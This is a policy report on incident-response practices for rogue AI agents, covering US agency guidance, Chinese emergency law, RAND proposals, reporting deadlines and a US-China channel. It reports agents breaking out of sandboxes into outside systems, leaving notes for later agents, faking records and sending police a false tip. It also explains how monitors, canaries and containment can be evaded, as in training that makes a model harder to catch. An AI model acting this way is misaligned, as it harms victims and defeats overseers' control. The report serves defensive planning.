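The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which closely match the cycle that emergency managers already use. The agencies cite an existing standard for nine of the ten steps under the first practice. The tenth, which doesn't apply to tools like firewalls, is to tell agents clearly what their task covers and what they must not do. AISI had failed to do this in its cyber tests.

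Plans sometimes change the advice they cite. The table separates steps that a careful company would take against any intruder from those that respond to a feature of AI agents. It follows a summary in the National Law Review for the later stages.

| Stage | Ordinary cybersecurity | Added or changed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give each account only the access it needs. Allow connections only to approved addresses. Hold drills. | State the limits of the task. Restrict messages between agents. Close off ways to copy the model's weights or run it unmonitored. |
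| Detect | Monitor machines and networks. Keep logs where an intruder can't change them. | Monitor the agent's reasoning. Treat its output as a possible attack on the monitor. |
| Respond | Preserve evidence. Cancel exposed passwords. Rebuild compromised machines. | Preserve weights and training checkpoints. Pause similar agents. Have people, and models from another family, check the findings. |
| Recover | Restore from verified copies. Fix the flaws. Test the controls before restarting. | Replay the agent's actions against the new controls. Avoid training the model to repeat or hide them. |
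| Report | Tell victims, authorities and, where appropriate, the public. | Explain why the agent acted, as well as what it broke into. Share near-misses with two federal AI centres. |

Most of the left-hand column would have been good advice in 2017. Some of it becomes more important with AI agents. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams can't fix every flaw, so they usually start with the ones attackers are most likely to find. A weak password on an internal test network is a low priority by that standard, but it should become a higher one if thousands of agents are working inside the network.

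The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after one use. If OpenAI had done this with its package store, agents could not have left notes there for later agents. Another step is for senior leaders to approve the risk before a run starts or resumes. That works only if they know what has gone wrong, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board when testing resumed on 7 July.

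The practices suggest using canaries for detection. These are decoys that an agent has no reason to touch unless it has left its permitted area. Banks and software firms have used similar decoys against human intruders for years. Legitimate work should rarely set off a decoy, which makes decoys useful as triggers for automatic halts. However, they won't detect an agent that never encounters one.

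The response stage includes shutting down the affected agents automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. A shop usually stays open when its security camera breaks, but a developer has more reason to stop because the agent may have disabled the monitor. Under such a policy, however, an unreliable monitor will interrupt a lot of harmless work.

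The least familiar step is "training-safe recovery". Suppose a model leaves its sandbox 100 times during training, and the developer penalises it each of the 60 times the monitor catches it. The penalties can fall because the model leaves less often or because it becomes harder to catch. If it still leaves 100 times but the monitor catches it only 10 times, the penalties fall by 83%, and the developer might easily mistake this for a successful repair. Antibiotic treatment that kills most of the bacteria but leaves the resistant ones to multiply is a closer precedent than a hospital's cleanup after WannaCry, where nothing like this happens.

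### Advice for developers and for their victims

The agencies wrote these practices after the incidents of summer 2026, so the very close fit between the two shows that the agencies learned from those incidents. It is weak evidence that the practices would work against a different one. Britain's influenza plan shows how long a plan can continue to reflect the one emergency its writers expected.

NIST is still working on the subject. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, summarises a meeting of more than 400 people the previous May. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its general guide into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part could cover some of what the October definition leaves out, such as a secure model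 that gives dangerously wrong answers. The workshop report warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar conclusion about SP 800-61. It wants companies to assess whether they can observe what an AI system is doing and contain it, partly because a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

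The October practices are also mainly for developers and testers, but by the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Hugging Face and Services Australia, for example, were not training or testing the agents that broke into their systems. The executive also points out that the practices list four things to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. An agent usually can't rewrite the receiving company's own records of those accounts. The executive's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but the faked records in the Hugging Face attack suggest that this gap is real.

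Other guidance narrows the gap for companies that use agents. Five months before the October document, the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, although the National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agentic AI. The joint guidance is 30 pages long and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. They are for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, and include starting with low-risk tasks. This helps a company whose own agent goes wrong, but a company attacked by someone else's agent has to rely mostly on ordinary intrusion response.

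To help such victims, the October practices say developers should open a channel through which outsiders can report a suspected incident, and should send timelines and transcripts to the victims' responders. The channel is useful only to a victim who can guess which developer to contact, and Hugging Face could not.

### China's four-phase law

China's national plan of February 2025 added AI to a system that covers all kinds of emergencies. The system grew out of the 2003 SARS outbreak, which exposed how slowly local officials reported bad news to their superiors. China adopted its Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in 2024, after COVID-19. The law divides emergency work into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

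The advantage is that the law already makes governments responsible for leading the response, gives them emergency powers and requires them to keep reserves of supplies. It also provides for four colour-coded warning levels, from blue to red, for emergencies that officials can foresee.

Two parts of the system depend on conditions that AI may remove. The first is the rule that county governments have primary responsibility for emergencies in their area. This makes sense for a flood, because the people nearest to it can act first. In an AI shock, the people best able to act may be a developer's engineers a thousand kilometres from the victims. The law partly allows for this, since responsibility passes to a higher level of government when an emergency crosses a boundary. An AI agent operating across many provinces would therefore become the central government's responsibility almost at once,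 and the local stage might only delay the response.

The second is a measurable sign of danger. Hydrologists can issue a red warning because they know what a certain river level means, but AI systems have no agreed equivalent. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes using the safety policies that leading developers already write. Under these policies, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and decides beforehand what precautions each result would require. The tests would give officials something to measure, but they show only what a model could do, whereas a river gauge can also show that a flood has begun.

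### Early proposals and RAND's recommendations

American researchers were discussing similar ideas well before the October practices. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. It examines how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The October practices deal directly with only the first, though their controls on copying weights would also make theft harder.

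In July 2025 RAND published its own recommendations on loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to it, which warning signs to watch for, or when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection. They also recommended that governments track computing resources and consider compulsory reporting, and that developers set and rehearse escalation procedures. Their other proposals included secure channels for whistleblowers and containment measures that developers could deploy quickly.

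Several of these recommendations have since become policy somewhere. The United States has an official definition of a control incident, though other countries have not adopted it, and some reporting is now compulsory. Setting the missing threshold has proved harder. Under the October practices, each company is supposed to create its own severity scores, and the agencies list a common scale under future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer might treat an escaped agent as an emergency while another opens a routine support ticket.

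Somani and colleagues also warned that firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. Most plans place containment after detection in the emergency cycle, but that risk means some containment measures, such as restricting what an agent can buy or copy, have to be in place before there is anything to detect.

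### Reporting deadlines

Incident reporting is an old tool in public health, aviation and cybersecurity. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now apply it to the developers of advanced AI models.

| Rule | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since January 2026. Fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
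| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Binding from January 2027. Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Binding. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The EU's code of practice for those models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the Act |
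| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | None of their own | Voluntary, on top of any legal duty to report |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. China's rules for cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators only four hours to report a serious incident.

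A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach and emailed the Australian agency after about 83 days. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived after about 57 days, or about 69 with a 15-day deadline. If it had found the breach within a day, the agency would have heard within 16 days even under the 15-day deadline. Late discovery is common. TechRadar's opinion piece notes that a false tip sent by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May.

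The duty to report also depends on how the law defines an incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report, whatever the deadline. The October definition is much wider. It covers any significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's controls, but reporting under it is optional.

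The reports go to regulators, who may be of little help to the victim. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, which would have had no particular reason to know whom to contact in Canberra. The October practices call for developers to notify the parties whose systems their agents compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach the final target. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts agree, this voluntary step could acquire some legal weight.

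### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline and quotes both governments. The two governments also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Washington said its next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". Each government's statement establishes the incident channel in a single sentence that does not define an incident.

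In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were still setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes the planned next step as a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Neither outlet reports a completed exchange or a warning sent over the channel.

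Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Each government controlled its own missiles and could usually say reliably what they were doing. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows what every agent running at a private company is doing. In July the US government could not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because OpenAI did not know about it. A channel between governments speeds up only the last stage of getting a warning from a company to a foreign victim.

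It could still help with attribution, the difficulty that dominated RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. A quick message from the other country saying that it was also under attack would be useful evidence if the recipient believed it. But a state that had launched the attack would have good reason to send the same message, so investigators would need technical data they could check, which the two governments may be reluctant to share.

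### Six borrowed tools

The plans use six tools from earlier crises, each of which depends on a supporting condition.

| Tool | Supporting condition | Plan that uses it | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named lead authority | The leader has the information and power to stop the harm | China's Emergency Response Law | Whoever can stop the agent may be a company outside the leader's reach |
| Incident reporting | Someone discovers the incident, and the report reaches people who can act | Laws in California, New York and the EU; the October practices | Deadlines start at discovery, and some definitions are narrow |
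| Exercises | The rehearsal resembles the event and includes those who would respond | The October practices; CISA's exercises | Developers may rehearse without their victims, and a scripted agent doesn't adapt |
| Isolation | Responders control every route, and can bear to lose the service | The October practices; CISA's CI Fortify | Agents may hold credentials for many systems |
| Stockpiled capacity | Planners know what will run short and can store it | China's emergency reserves; clean copies under the October practices | The October practices include no shared reserve of computing capacity |
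| Cross-border contact | Each side knows what is happening at home and believes the other | The US-China channel | The channel was unfinished in November, and companies hold the information |

The lead authority needs the power to make decisions as well as a legal title. Under the October practices, a developer may send reports to CISA, law enforcement, and AI centres at NIST and the NSA, but it still decides whether to stop its agents. This arrangement is quick if the developer cooperates. If it hesitates, someone else needs the power to decide, and Chinese law is clearer on that point. A strong lead authority also raises the usual worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency.

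Official advice on infrastructure is more developed for isolation than for any other tool. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help operators of critical infrastructure keep essential services running during large cyberattacks and geopolitical crises. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* describes the initiative's two main tasks as isolating vital systems and recovering them. Operators should prepare to maintain a minimum set of operations without the internet, telephones, cloud services or outside suppliers. CISA and its partners published guidance on isolation in July and were working on recovery guidance in September.

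A water company that could run without the cloud could also run without an AI provider, so CI Fortify is relevant to AI shocks even though it is not specifically about AI. It addresses the condition that planners most often overlook, whether people can tolerate losing what they disconnect. Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist in industrial control systems, warned that small, separate tests can pass even when a test of the whole system would fail. He also said that operators could start small, for example by checking whether staff can reach one another by a backup method.

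Isolating one machine may not contain an AI agent. Suppose an agent runs on one server and holds keys to a code repository, a cloud account and a payment service. Disconnecting the server stops that copy, but programs it has started in the cloud account keep running, and any other agent with the keys can continue the work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted responders to contain an agent based on its permissions, which means cancelling its credentials everywhere, and to keep better records of the accounts that agents use. A company without these records would have to reconstruct them during the emergency.

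Workshop participants also wanted exercises in which AI agents fail, not only ones in which attackers target the agents. Such an exercise should include the model's provider, the cloud company and the customer, because each sees only part of the evidence. Even then, a referee reading the agent's moves from a script can't reproduce an opponent that reacts. Using a real agent would be more realistic, but the October practices advise using AI systems to attack a company's controls only where actions outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems.

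Stockpiling has received the least attention. Under the October practices, a developer should keep verified copies of its weights, software and settings so that it can rebuild after an incident. These copies are cheap to store and serve roughly the same purpose as a hospital's good backups did in 2017. But customers of a suspended model also need a substitute and the computing capacity to run it, and the ten practices do not include keeping that capacity in reserve.
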